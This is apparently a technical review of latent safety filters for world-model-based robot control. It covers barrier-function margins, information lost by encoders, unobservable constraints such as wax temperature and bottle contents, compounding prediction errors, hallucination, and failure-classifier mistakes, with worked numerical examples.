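A world model is usually trained to predict its own next latent state, so it doesn't have to predict anything the encoder has left out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) points out that this objective doesn't force the encoder to preserve any particular physical direction. The latent states can vary widely and still lack the unstable quantities that a controller needs to stabilize. Training the model to reconstruct images doesn't guarantee that the encoder keeps safety information either. According to the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a latent state may retain enough for image reconstruction or a good average reward and still lack what is needed to predict a hazard.

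Safety labels can help, but how much depends on how they are used in training. When Mootz and colleagues trained the world model to also predict safety labels, the resulting filter judged both scenes correctly in 10% of the pairs. With a separate encoder trained on the labels alone, it did so in 86%. They also define a measure called the overlap, which is how many safe actions a simple filter has to reject when it uses a given encoder.

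### Carrying a latent barrier over to the real system

In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked out what we can conclude about the real system from a proof that a controller keeps the latent model safe.

Their controller chooses its action from the latent state z alone, and the proof uses a barrier function B(z). In continuous time, the condition on the barrier is that under the latent model

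dB/dt ≥ −αB

Here α is a rate, and a larger α lets the barrier fall faster. (In the discrete-time condition given earlier, α was the share of the barrier that has to remain after each step, so a larger α meant a slower fall.)

The latent model only approximates how the latent state moves. The latent-model error is the largest difference, over all physical states under consideration, between the latent state's actual motion, obtained by encoding the physical system as it moves, and the motion the model predicts. This error is written γ in the papers, but γ already stands for the discount factor, so the symbol here is ε_z.

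If L limits the steepness of B, this error can change the barrier's rate of change by at most Lε_z. Along the real motion, then,

dB/dt ≥ −αB − Lε_z

When B falls to −Lε_z/α, the right-hand side is zero and B can't fall any further, so a system that starts with B at or above that value never drops below it. The margin is proportional to the model error.

Lutkus and colleagues prove the same margin for discrete time, where α is the largest fraction of its value that the barrier may lose in one step. A small α amplifies the model error, as a small 1 − γ does in the bound on the safety value.

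In one example from Lutkus and colleagues, a controlled vehicle has to stay at least 4.5 units away from another vehicle that drives straight ahead. The full state has six numbers, which give the position and heading of each vehicle. The latent state has three, which give the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. An unmodelled disturbance of up to 1 unit per second acts on the controlled vehicle, so ε_z = 1. The barrier is the distance minus 5, which has a steepness of 1, and α is 2. The margin is therefore 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, and the vehicles never come closer than 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. They simulated the disturbance that pushes the vehicles together as hard as possible, and the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming too close to the other.

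Lutkus and colleagues also trained an encoder that compresses the four state variables of a cart and pole to two. They studied whether the controller brings this system close to rest, a question for which the theory has the same form. They estimated L as 25.6, the latent-model error ε_z as 0.0183 and the equivalent of α as 0.15, which gives a margin of 3.13. Calculating the effect of the model error directly, without multiplying separate worst cases for L and ε_z, gave 1.93. The formula was too pessimistic by a factor of about 1.6, which is modest for a worst-case bound. The estimates came from a grid of sample points, and Lutkus and colleagues say this doesn't rigorously verify the system.

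The safety result also requires that every latent state with B ≥ −Lε_z/α have a fiber without any unsafe states. This isn't restrictive in the vehicle example, because the encoder keeps the relative position and safety depends only on that. For a learned encoder, it may be very restrictive. Lutkus and colleagues mention in a footnote that a safe state drops out of the certified set if the encoder can't distinguish it from an unsafe one. For the encoder that keeps only the pole, every fiber contains a state in which the cart has left the track, so no latent state meets the condition and the result gives no safety guarantee.

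### The fiber defect

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian replace this all-or-nothing condition with a second margin. Let h(s) be the true safety of the physical state s, non-negative when s is safe. In each fiber they pick a reference state s_z. The fiber defect D(z) is the most by which safety can fall below that of the reference state within the fiber:

D(z) = maximum of h(s_z) − h(s) over all states s in the fiber that the system can reach

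States that are safer than the reference don't matter, and a fiber in which all states are equally safe has a defect of zero. Let D be the largest defect of any fiber the system can reach. The result also requires calibration, meaning that B(z) ≤ h(s_z), so the barrier never overstates the safety of the reference state. The designer has to make sure of this. It then follows that

h(s) ≥ B(z) − D(z) ≥ −(Lε_z/α + D)

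The proof combines three bounds. The actual state can be less safe than the reference state by at most D(z). The reference state is at least as safe as the barrier indicates. The barrier never falls below −Lε_z/α, by the argument of Lutkus and colleagues.

Because this floor is negative, it doesn't rule out an accident. With L = 1, ε_z = 0.1, α = 2 and D = 0.3, the floor is −0.35. To guarantee h ≥ 0, the designer has to subtract 0.35 from the barrier and show that the lowered barrier still satisfies the barrier condition. The filter can then keep the system in latent states where the original barrier is at least 0.3. But if the original barrier never exceeds 0.35, the lowered barrier is never positive and the filter can't certify anything useful.

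More accurate sensors don't reduce the defect. *From Points to Sets* (2026) handles uncertainty about the physical state by checking a set of latent states instead of a single one, and that set shrinks as measurements improve. But as Mootz and colleagues point out, a fiber depends on the encoder, and it stays the same size even if every measurement is exact.

### A failure that leaves no trace

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian also construct a system for which the defect is infinite. It has two coordinates, x and y, and an encoder that keeps only x:

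dx/dt = u + cy
dy/dt = bx − ay

Here u is the action and a, b and c are constants. The safety function is h = 1 − x − 0.5y, so a large y is dangerous. In the case that causes failure, c is zero and a is negative. Because c is zero, y does not affect x and the latent model dx/dt = u is exactly right, but y grows by itself because a is negative.

Suppose a = −1 and the controller does nothing. A run that starts at x = 0 and y = 0 stays there, and its safety value h is always 1. If the run starts at x = 0 and y = 0.1 instead, the hidden coordinate grows exponentially and h = 1 − 0.05e^t. The system becomes unsafe after about 3 seconds, and h is about −6.4 after 5 seconds. In both runs, the latent state and the action are always 0, and the latent barrier 1 − x is always 1.

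A certificate here is a function of the latent state that never exceeds the true safety of any state the system can reach. Among states with x = 0, true safety falls without limit as y grows, so no finite value is low enough for all of them, and no certificate exists.

A runtime monitor that receives only latent states and actions can't detect the failure either. The two runs produce identical records, so any rule based on them gives the same answer for both runs, even if it uses the entire history. Comparing predicted latent states with the ones that follow gives an error of exactly zero. This is consistent with the result of Lutkus and colleagues, which excludes a system in which every fiber contains an unsafe state. Detecting the failure requires information about y from outside the latent state.

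### What makes missing information harmless

The impossibility result holds only if the hidden coordinate never affects the latent state, the coordinate is unstable, and safety falls without limit as the coordinate grows. If any of these conditions fails, some safety guarantee is still possible.

If c is not zero, the hidden coordinate y affects how x moves, so one can calculate y = (dx/dt − u)/c. A small c magnifies measurement errors. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured rate of change becomes an error of 0.1 in y. Trained encoders may well let a little of the hidden quantity through. Mootz and colleagues say it is an open question how much history a filter would then need and how much noise it could tolerate.

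If a is positive, the hidden coordinate is stable and the defect is finite, though not necessarily small. In the researchers' simulations, b is 1, x stays at 0.5, and y starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent model is exact and the latent barrier is 0.5 in every case. For a = 0.8, y never exceeds 0.8. With y = 0 as the reference, the defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. For a = 0.5, y approaches 1 and true safety approaches zero. For a = 0.25, y approaches 2 and true safety approaches −0.5, while the barrier stays at 0.5.

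When the hidden part of the system is stable, we can also bound the defect D without searching each fiber. Suppose the distance between any two hidden states shrinks at a rate of at least a, the hidden part starts within V₀ of zero, and the rest of the system pushes it with a strength of at most κ. The hidden part then stays within V₀ + κ/a of zero, so two states in one fiber are at most 2(V₀ + κ/a) apart. Multiplying this distance by the steepness of h along the fiber gives an upper bound on D. In the example with a = 0.8, the bound is 0.5 × 2 × (0.8 + 0.5/0.8) = 1.43, while the actual defect is 0.4. The bound is easy to compute but may be too loose to leave a usable barrier.

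Finally, the fall in safety may level off. If 0.5 tanh(y) replaces 0.5y in the safety function, the hidden coordinate y can lower the function's value by at most 0.5. The function 1 − x − 0.5 is then a valid certificate, even though y still grows exponentially and doesn't affect the latent state.

For linear systems, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian give an exact condition on what the encoder can discard. Suppose the state s, action u and latent state z satisfy ds/dt = As + Gu and z = Cs, where A, G and C are fixed matrices. If two states produce the same latent states forever, the controller gives both the same actions. The actions cancel in the difference d between the two states, so d follows dd/dt = Ad and the controller can't influence it. Some of these hidden differences decay over time and others grow. The safety function is *safety-detectable* if it doesn't depend on any that grow.

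If this condition holds, every calibrated barrier carries over with a finite margin; otherwise, no continuous function of the latent state is a certificate. This is because adding or subtracting a tiny difference in any run's starting state, chosen so that it grows over time, gives two new runs with the same latent states as the original. One of the two becomes less and less safe without limit. Giving the controller a memory doesn't help, because all three runs also have identical histories.

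The result requires the starting states and the visible part of the system to be bounded, and its impossibility half also requires a run whose safety doesn't rise without limit. The result excludes hidden quantities that on their own would neither decay nor grow exponentially. The cart under the balanced pole is one such case, because it can coast at a constant speed until it leaves the track, so it needs a direct proof that no certificate exists.

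Engineers who know A and C can check the condition before training a controller or barrier. The condition is also weaker than the standard requirement in control theory that no unstable quantity be hidden, because it allows a growing quantity to stay hidden if safety doesn't depend on it.

Mousavi, Mestres and Ames (2026), in *Functional Observers for Output-Feedback Safety with High-Order Control Barrier Functions*, reach a similar conclusion for linear systems with ordinary sensors and no learned encoder. A safety filter needs only certain combinations of state variables, which it can estimate from the sensor readings as long as the hidden quantities affecting the constraint decay over time. If they don't decay, tuning the barrier can't compensate. Their filter runs an estimator alongside the system, so its safety margin shrinks towards zero as the estimate improves. A filter that uses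 only the current latent state must always keep a margin for the fiber defect. But the estimator requires exact knowledge of the linear dynamics and a bound on its initial error, and a robot that learns its dynamics from images has neither.

### Estimating the defect of learned encoders

To see how large the two margins are in practice, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian trained 60 small encoders on the cart and pole, using 40 eight-second runs under an expert controller. Each encoder turns the four state variables into two latent numbers. Thirty encoders learned to predict how their latent numbers change over time and to support imitation of the expert. The other 30 used the same random seeds but added a safety-readout loss, which favors latent states from which a linear formula can recover the cart's position.

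The two variants imitated the expert equally well. The average error in the recovered position fell from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm with the readout loss. Safety was 1 in the middle of the track and 0 at either end, so a difference of 0.1 in safety corresponds to 20 cm.

| | Plain encoders | With safety-readout loss |
|---|---|---|
| Range of estimated latent-model error | 0.23 to 2.27 | 0.38 to 3.49 |
| Mean estimated latent-model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
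| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound (α = 4) | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

Choosing an encoder by model error would, if anything, have favored the wrong variant, because the two variants' error ranges overlapped and the encoders with the readout loss had slightly higher error on average. The ranges of their fiber defects didn't overlap. A defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 m of cart position on a track that extends 2 m to either side. Some plain encoders gave nearly the same latent state to a cart near the middle and one about 1.5 m away.

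A bound is usable if the barrier's highest value exceeds the estimated sum Lε_z/α + D, which leaves some part of the track where the theorem could guarantee safety. For the encoders with the readout loss, most of this sum came from the model error term, Lε_z/α, which averaged 0.345. This term shrinks as α increases, so 3 of these 30 encoders had a usable bound at α = 1, 19 had one at α = 2, and all 30 had one at α = 8. None of the plain encoders had one at any of these values.

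The plain encoders were no more dangerous in these tests. All but one kept the cart on the track, and the researchers excluded that one from the count. The experiment therefore measures how much the theorem can establish about an encoder, not how often the cart fails. The excluded encoder does illustrate the defect, because in one run its cart reached the end of the track while the latent barrier was still 0.26.

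Mootz and colleagues caution that all their estimates come from sampled runs and that their estimate of the defect can be too high or too low, so it certifies nothing. The experiments involve no actual safety filter. The encoders take the physical state itself as input, and training uses the true states, their rates of change and an expert with full information, none of which is available for an object like a bag of Skittles. The theory assumes an encoder that maps each physical state smoothly to one latent state, whereas many image-based world models carry a memory of earlier observations. It also assumes that true safety, h, is known. If h is estimated, as it is with a failure classifier, its error adds another margin.

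### Constraints that a camera cannot measure

Safety information can also be missing from the images themselves. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study this case with experiments on a real robot arm in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* They distinguish two problems. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether a failure is happening now. In a prediction gap, they reveal a failure once it happens, but don't show beforehand that it is coming.

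One experiment created an estimation gap by having a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax was not allowed to exceed 72°C. An infrared camera measured its temperature, while a colour camera showed only whether it had visibly melted. The researchers trained one world model on colour images and another on both colour and infrared images, using 180 recordings in which a person lifted the pan. They then built a latent safety filter on each model. The task policy kept the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to intervene. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with both cameras, but in only 3 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

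The reason is easier to see in a simulated version, the Thermal Unicycle. A vehicle heats up while it is inside a hot disc, but colour images show overheating only after it has left. A safety policy trained on colour and infrared images accelerates out of the disc before the vehicle overheats. One trained only on colour images stops inside the disc. Stopping is correct in that policy's latent space, because no failure appears there as long as the vehicle stays in the disc. Solving the safety Bellman equation more accurately would only make the policy better at avoiding images that show overheating.

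Kim and colleagues propose using mutual information to diagnose estimation gaps. Mutual information is the amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about a label, in this case whether the system is safe or failed. They divide it by the total uncertainty about the label, so a score of 0 means that the observation contains no information about the label, and 1 means that it fully determines the label. They estimate the score by training a linear classifier on the encoder's output. This gives a lower bound, so a low score may also mean that the classifier couldn't extract information that was in the output.

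| Task and additional sensor | Colour camera | Additional sensor | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax melting, infrared | 0.221 | 0.801 | 0.853 |
| Thermal Unicycle, infrared | 0.182 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Rice pouring, touch | 0.962 | 0.221 | 0.968 |

Because most samples are safe, a classifier can have high accuracy and still miss many of the failures. For the wax, the classifier that used colour images was 87% accurate, and the one that used infrared images was 97% accurate.

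The rice task in the last row creates a prediction gap. The arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full or empty, and spilling more than five grains counts as a failure. The colour camera scores 0.962 because spilled rice is easy to see, but before the spill a full bottle looks like an empty one. In 50 pours from a full bottle, the model trained on colour images gave a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper did so for only one sequence.

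Kim and colleagues therefore add a diagnostic that tests prediction. The world model receives a few recorded steps and predicts what follows, and the failure classifier classifies the predicted states. Overall accuracy on this test is also a poor guide. On the rice recordings it was 98.2% with colour images alone and 98.5% with touch, although the two models behaved very differently in the actual pours. The gap shows only in the samples where the models disagreed, where the model with touch was right about 75% of the time. For the wax, the overall difference was clear, at 83.4% for the colour model and 97.6% for the other model. Most of the colour model's mistakes were false alarms. In one recording, it predicted that a safe lift of the pan would end in overheating. Training a safety policy on such predictions gives it little incentive to lift the pan.

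### Training with a sensor the robot won't have

The remedy for the wax task uses the infrared camera only during training. The world model receives colour images but has to reconstruct both the colour and the infrared image. A filter built on this model lifted the pan in all 20 trials, up from 3 of 20. On the recordings, the model predicted overheating nearly as well as the model with both cameras.

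The extra supervision did not improve the mutual-information score, which was 0.15, compared with 0.221 for the ordinary colour model. This makes sense because a different training target can't add temperature to a colour image. The filter learned how to intervene but still couldn't tell when. The infrared brightness that counts as overheating was 0.75, and the filter with both cameras stepped in at 0.695 on average (standard deviation 0.073). The filter with extra supervision stepped in at 0.522 on average (standard deviation 0.208), so it acted much earlier than necessary and its timing varied a lot. The experiments can't show whether the improvement came from better latent states or from better predictions of what an action does.

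In the rice-pouring task, Kim and colleagues left the world model unchanged and made the filter more cautious by setting its threshold with conformal prediction. The filter with touch and the camera-only filter then each let the arm pour from a full bottle in 14% of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the camera-only filter in 18%. If the encoder maps full and empty bottles to the same latent state, a filter that blocks pouring from a full bottle must also block pouring from an empty one.

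Both the infrared supervision and the safety-readout loss for the cart require someone to know which quantity is missing and to measure it while collecting the training data. Kim and colleagues hid the temperature and the bottle's contents on purpose, and acknowledge that finding out what a latent state lacks is harder in more complex environments.

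## Prediction errors of the world model

Even when the latent state retains everything that matters for safety, the dynamics model can predict the wrong next state. Nakamura and colleagues trained the bag's dynamics model to predict the next latent state from the latent states of the last three real frames. In imagination, the model soon runs out of real frames and has to use its own predictions as inputs, which contain errors that its training inputs did not.

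One-step errors have several causes. The recordings may lack the situation or the action. The model may be biased even in situations that the recordings cover well. The physics may have changed since the recordings were made. The outcome may also be partly random, so no single prediction can be right every time.

### How errors grow over an imagined sequence

Suppose the real system and the model start in the same state and receive the same actions, and let e_n be the distance between the real and the predicted state after n steps. As before, ε_f is the largest one-step error. K is a Lipschitz constant of the true dynamics, so two states a distance d apart are at most K·d apart one step later. At each step, the existing gap grows by a factor of at most K and the model adds an error of at most ε_f:

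e_(n+1) ≤ K·e_n + ε_f

Starting from e_0 = 0, this gives the sum ε_f(1 + K + … + K^(n−1)) that Asadi and colleagues derived. For any K other than 1, it equals

e_n ≤ ε_f (K^n − 1) / (K − 1)

If K is 1, the limit is n·ε_f. If K is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and the limit never exceeds ε_f/(1 − K). The table gives the limit for ε_f = 0.01.

| K | After 10 steps | After 25 steps | After 50 steps |
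|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.025 (Dubins car) | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.26 | 4.72 | 455 |

The car's prediction error comes fairly close to its limit. If the model predicts a heading change 0.01 radians too far to the left at every step of a straight drive, then after 25 steps the heading is off by 0.25 radians and the position by about 0.15 m, for a combined distance of 0.29. K can be much larger where small differences decide the outcome, such as whether a block nudged by the robot tips over or settles back. The bound on the safety value already accounts for this growth, because the steepness L of the value function depends on K.

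A single distance can also fail to show where the error is. *MEND* (2026), a method for finding and repairing errors in latent predictions, divides the latent state by image patch and finds that errors become more concentrated in particular patches as they grow. The bag's latent state has 256 patches per image, and a spilled Skittle may cover only one or two of them. A model that predicts all the other patches perfectly can therefore have a very low average error and still miss the spill.

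### What short training sequences cost

Nakamura and colleagues limited the growth of errors by stopping each imagined sequence after 25 steps, but they set the discount factor γ to 0.9999. In the earlier example with margins of 1 and −1, this γ makes the value of a doomed state negative even if the failure is 6,900 steps away. The value function therefore has to account for failures far beyond the end of any sequence it trains on.

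This is possible because each update uses only the margin at one state and the value of the next. Information about a failure moves back one step at a time, and it can pass from one sequence to another if both visit similar states. Suppose the robot can't avoid a crash 40 steps ahead. No 25-step sequence from its current state reaches the crash, so V can be right only if the network has already learned low values from other sequences that start closer to the crash.

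Short sequences thus make the filter depend more on the recordings, which must include starting points all along the way to a failure. The car's 2,000 random drives easily provided these in an arena 2 m across. If the recordings leave out the middle of a long task, V has to extrapolate there. The safety policy also can't practise a rescue that leads more than 25 steps away from every recorded situation.

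### Missing data can cause caution or false safety

When Nakamura and colleagues left all right turns out of the recordings, the car's filter was too cautious. The safety value depends on the best available action, and the model couldn't predict that a right turn would save the car where no other action could. The researchers show this result as a map of the unsafe set and give no error rates.

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, describe a gap with the opposite effect. Their car has to avoid two regions, and the recordings never show it entering one of them. When the model predicts the car driving into that region, the predicted car jumps to somewhere safe. The classifier then detects no failure in the rest of the sequence, so the value is too high.

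Missing data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive, depending on what is missing. A model trained without recordings of rescues underestimates what the robot can still do, which makes the filter too cautious. The filter becomes too permissive if the recordings lack accidents, because the model may predict a harmless outcome instead. Recordings of careful operation contain many rescues and few accidents, so they tend to make the filter too permissive. Seo and colleagues tested this with 1,000 drives by an expert controller that always turned away in time, plus 50 random drives. An ordinary latent safety filter trained on these recordings classified unsafe states as safe. Nakamura and colleagues list the world model's need for some unsafe data as a limitation, because the filter can only prevent outcomes that the model can predict.

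Even if prediction errors are equally likely to raise or lower a value, they are more likely to make an unsafe state look safe than a safe state look unsafe, because the value function uses the action with the best predicted result. Suppose all three of the car's actions lead to a value of −0.05, so the car cannot avoid failure, and prediction errors independently raise or lower each value by 0.1 with equal probability. The state looks safe if at least one error is upwards, which has a probability of 7/8. If all three actions instead lead to a value of +0.05, the state looks unsafe only if all three errors are downwards, which has a probability of 1/8.

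In a simulated task where a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, Seo and colleagues found that an ordinary latent safety filter reduced the failure rate only from 41% to 30%. They attribute the remaining failures to the filter overestimating the safety of unfamiliar actions.

### How much data coverage explains

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) argue that missing data is the main cause of prediction errors in general. They define hallucination as a prediction that looks plausible but departs from reality. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, including robot manipulation, walking and arcade games, and trained a 350-million-parameter world model on 200 of the tasks.

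They found three kinds of hallucination:

- The encoder replaces an unfamiliar scene with a familiar one. Given a new maze, for example, it may put the walls of a maze from the training data around the right starting point and goal.
- The dynamics model ignores the action. Hansen and Wang test for this by swapping actions between sequences and checking whether the prediction error rises by at least 10%.
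- The imagined sequence departs from what is physically possible, as when a ball in the game Pong reappears in play after a goal. They count a sequence as divergent if its frames match the real ones no better than a repeated copy of the last frame seen.

A world model whose predictions don't depend on the action is particularly harmful for a safety filter, which has to compare actions. If the model predicts the same result for every action, the filter can't identify which one would prevent an accident.

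Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signals that need no labels. The first is how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much a prediction still changes in the last stages of its computation, and the third is how much predictions differ between random seeds. Hansen and Wang divided each signal by the typical amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 test sequences of 24 frames, each signal's rank correlation with the actual error was about 0.80 in absolute value.

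The next test measured how well the signals detect hallucinations, using the probability that a case with a hallucination scores higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The signals scored 0.87 to 0.89 for ignored actions and 0.92 to 0.94 for divergent sequences. However, the amount of motion in the scene alone scored 0.93 for divergent sequences, so the signals add little there. The number of training frames for a task scored only 0.60 and 0.53. If coverage explains the errors, it must mean the variety of situations in the recordings, because the amount of footage predicts them poorly.

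The stronger evidence comes from changing the training data. When Hansen and Wang trained the model further with equal weight on each task instead of each frame, all three warning signals fell. On ten tasks the model had never seen, its predicted frames had roughly 18 times the squared error of repeating the last frame. After they trained it on 50 recordings per task, chosen using the model's own warning signal, its squared error was about half that of repeating the last frame. Retraining the dynamics model alone barely helped, because the encoder still represented the new scenes poorly.

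More accurate predicted frames did not always improve control. Hansen and Wang used the model to plan 32 steps ahead and scored the result between 0 and 1. The score was 0.276 before the model had any recordings of the new tasks and 0.325 with recordings selected using the warning signal. With recordings in which the robot did nothing, the score fell to 0.163, although the predicted frames had become far more accurate. These scores come from only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. All the tasks were simulated, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the findings apply to real robots with noisy sensors.

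### Imagined sequences that drift back to familiar states

More data would not necessarily remove a bias in the model itself. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent state-space model, the type of world model that Nakamura and colleagues used for the car. They trained it on four simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure run, with five training runs per task. They also trained five networks to predict the next latent state. Disagreement among such networks is a common sign that a prediction is unreliable, and some filters use it while the robot is operating.

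For each training run, Berger and colleagues picked the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They used the world model to predict sequences of 50 steps from each state, then ran the same actions in the simulator and compared the positions of the body parts. The error grew from both kinds of starting state, but the disagreement did not. It stayed low from familiar states, and from unfamiliar ones it started high but quickly fell to the same low level.

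They attribute this to the model pulling imagined sequences towards states that are common in its training data. Once a sequence reaches those states, the five networks make similar predictions, although the real system is in a different state. The growth formula also holds if K is a Lipschitz constant of the model instead of the true dynamics. A model with this pull has a small K in that sense but a large ε_f. Two imagined sequences may converge, which looks stable, while each pull towards common states adds a new error. With K = 0.9, the limit on the error is 0.5 for ε_f = 0.05 and 0.1 for ε_f = 0.01.

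Berger and colleagues call their evidence for this pull qualitative because it rests on two-dimensional plots of the latent states, but they measured the mismatch between error and disagreement directly. They also found that the imagined sequences consistently overestimated rewards, probably because a well-trained controller spends most of its time in high-reward states. They did not test a safety filter, but if most of a filter's recordings are safe, the same pull would make dangerous situations turn out well in the imagined sequences.

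These results seem to conflict with the correlation of 0.80 that Hansen and Wang report. Hansen and Wang used a different type of model and compared whole sequences from 200 tasks, whereas Berger and colleagues followed the error from step to step within a sequence. A signal can show which tasks a model handles badly and still fail to show that a particular sequence has gone wrong by step 40. A filter needs both kinds of warning. Seo and colleagues, whose filter relies on disagreement, acknowledge that a prediction can be wrong even where the data look familiar.

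### A bag that behaves differently

Nakamura and colleagues trained the bag filter only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. To test it elsewhere, they replayed a recorded arm movement known to cause a spill and let the filter intervene. It prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags, and from a red one on a black tablecloth. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&Ms. With the classic M&Ms, the filter started to intervene before the spill, but either too late to prevent it or with the wrong movements.

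M&M bags are stiffer and more papery than Skittles bags, and the sweets differ in weight. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised all of them as bags of sweets, while the dynamics model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. Ignoring colour helps when the bags behave alike, but if they move differently, similar latent states may lead the model to predict the motion of the wrong bag, without any sign that the situation is new. The test replays one recorded movement, so it shows that such failures happen but not how often.

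More recordings of Skittles bags would not fix this. An error bound measured on them doesn't cover the M&Ms either, because the true dynamics f are different.

### When an average hides a fatal outcome

Even a perfect model sometimes can't predict which outcome will occur. In *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*, Seo and Bajcsy (2026) give the example of a robot sliding a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same motion may deliver the egg intact or flip it over, depending on things the robot can't see, such as the amount of oil on the spatula. The model can then only assign probabilities to the outcomes, and the latent safety Bellman equation averages the value over those outcomes.

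Suppose the robot holds the egg in a position from which its best motion leads to a value of 1 with a probability of 90% and to a flipped egg, with a value of −1, otherwise. With γ close to 1 and a current margin of 1, the value of this position is about

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

A filter with a threshold of 0.3 lets the robot move into this position, although one egg in ten will end up upside down. The filter would accept any failure probability below 35%. If the flipped egg had a value of −0.1 instead, the filter would accept a failure probability of up to 64%, because a negative value closer to zero lowers the average less.

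A model that predicts only one next state can predict a safe result even when every possible outcome is a failure. The bag's dynamics model was trained to minimize squared error, and when there are two possible outcomes, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their mean. Suppose a push sends a cup 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right with equal probability, on a table that extends 0.6 m to either side. The cup falls off in both cases, with a margin of −0.4. The mean position is the middle of the table, where the margin is +0.6, so the model predicts that the push is safe.

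Seo and Bajcsy also use a version of the Dubins car whose steering reverses at random. In one situation, turning right looks safe, but the car hits the obstacle if the steering reverses. Driving straight is safe either way, because there is no turn to reverse. An average over outcomes may hide this difference if the good outcome has a high enough value. Nakamura and colleagues mention in a footnote that one could replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, or with the worst of several sampled predictions. Either change makes the filter more cautious, but several samples can still miss a rare outcome. Ten samples miss an outcome with a 5% probability about 60% of the time.

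## Errors of the failure classifier

The world model may correctly predict that the Skittles will roll out of the bag, but the filter prevents this only if the failure classifier labels the predicted state a failure. The value function learns what counts as a failure only from the classifier, so the filter isn't trained to avoid failures the classifier misses.

### What the training loss fixes

The classifier's hinge loss, given earlier, averages safe and failed examples separately so that the safe images don't outweigh the rare failures. With 10,000 safe and 100 failed examples, missing one failure adds as much to the loss as 100 false alarms of the same size.

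The loss fixes the sign of the output on the training examples but not its scale. With δ = 0.1, a bag lying flat may get 0.1 and a bag about to spill may get 5, both with zero loss, so the output does not measure distance to failure.

Value learning needs a bounded margin, so researchers often pass the classifier's output ℓ through the function tanh, which turns any number into one between −1 and 1. Kim and colleagues use tanh(0.1·ℓ), while Nakamura and colleagues use tanh(ℓ) in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. An output of 0.75 becomes a margin of 0.07 with the first function and 0.64 with the second. A uniform margin error of 0.05 would be most of the first margin but less than a tenth of the second.

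For the exact undiscounted value function, two classifiers that agree on the sign of every state's margin give the same unsafe set, even if their margins differ in scale. This is because the smallest margin on a trajectory is negative exactly when some state on it has a negative margin.

Discounting changes this, because the discounted value averages margins from different times. Suppose an unavoidable failure is k steps away, and the margin is m until the failure and −n when it happens. The discounted value is then m − (m + n)γ^k. The table shows how far ahead a filter detects the failure with γ = 0.99, a threshold of zero and steps of 0.05 seconds.

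| Margin before the failure | Margin at the failure | Detects the failure up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 9 steps ahead (0.45 s) |
| 1 | −1 | 68 steps ahead (3.4 s) |
| 0.1 | −1 | 238 steps ahead (11.9 s) |

All three classifiers label every state correctly and have zero training loss for δ = 0.1, so the loss does not favour the third over the first.

### How one wrong label spreads

A trolley without brakes rolls along a track through positions 0 to 10, one per step. At position 3 it can switch to a siding, where it is safe forever. At position 10 it falls off the end of the track. The failure set contains only position 10, but the unsafe set contains positions 4 to 10, because the trolley can't leave the track after position 3.

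If the classifier misses position 10, it still classifies 11 of the 12 states correctly, counting the siding as one state. But with no state marked as a failure, the value function labels all seven unsafe positions safe. It is correct for only 5 of the 12 states, even though it solves its equation exactly.

False alarms spread in the same way. Suppose the track leads safely into a station at position 10, and the classifier wrongly marks position 7 as a failure. Positions 4 to 7 then look unsafe, so the filter always sends the trolley onto the siding, and the trolley never reaches the station. In one simulation by Nakamura and colleagues, a Dubins car must pass two round obstacles with a radius of 0.5 whose centres are 1.3 apart. The gap between them is 0.3 wide, so a classifier that places each obstacle's edge 0.15 too far out marks the whole gap as a failure.

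The effect of wrong labels depends on where they are. Suppose a classifier for the original Dubins car recognises only a ring 6 cm wide along the inside edge of the obstacle. It misses 77% of the obstacle's area, but the car moves only 5 cm per step, so every path into the obstacle still lands in the ring. The unsafe set outside the obstacle is therefore exactly right.

Now suppose the classifier instead misses the outer 10 cm of the obstacle, which is 36% of its area. A car heading straight for the centre has to start turning at least 1.02 m from the centre, but with this classifier it appears able to wait until 0.89 m. If it does, it drives 10 cm into the obstacle. Ranking the two classifiers by their accuracy averaged over all states would put them in the wrong order.

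### Where wrong labels come from

The classifier's training data may not cover enough failures. For example, the demonstrations of Skittles spills all used the same kind of bag. A type of failure missing from the data doesn't affect the training loss, so the loss can be zero even if the classifier misses every failure of that type.

People who label images by hand can also overlook small failures, such as a single Skittle behind the bag. Nakamura and colleagues tested their original filter on a task policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 lifts without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single Skittle. The reason could be that the classifier is poor at detecting small spills, but the researchers didn't trace the failures to any one part of the filter.

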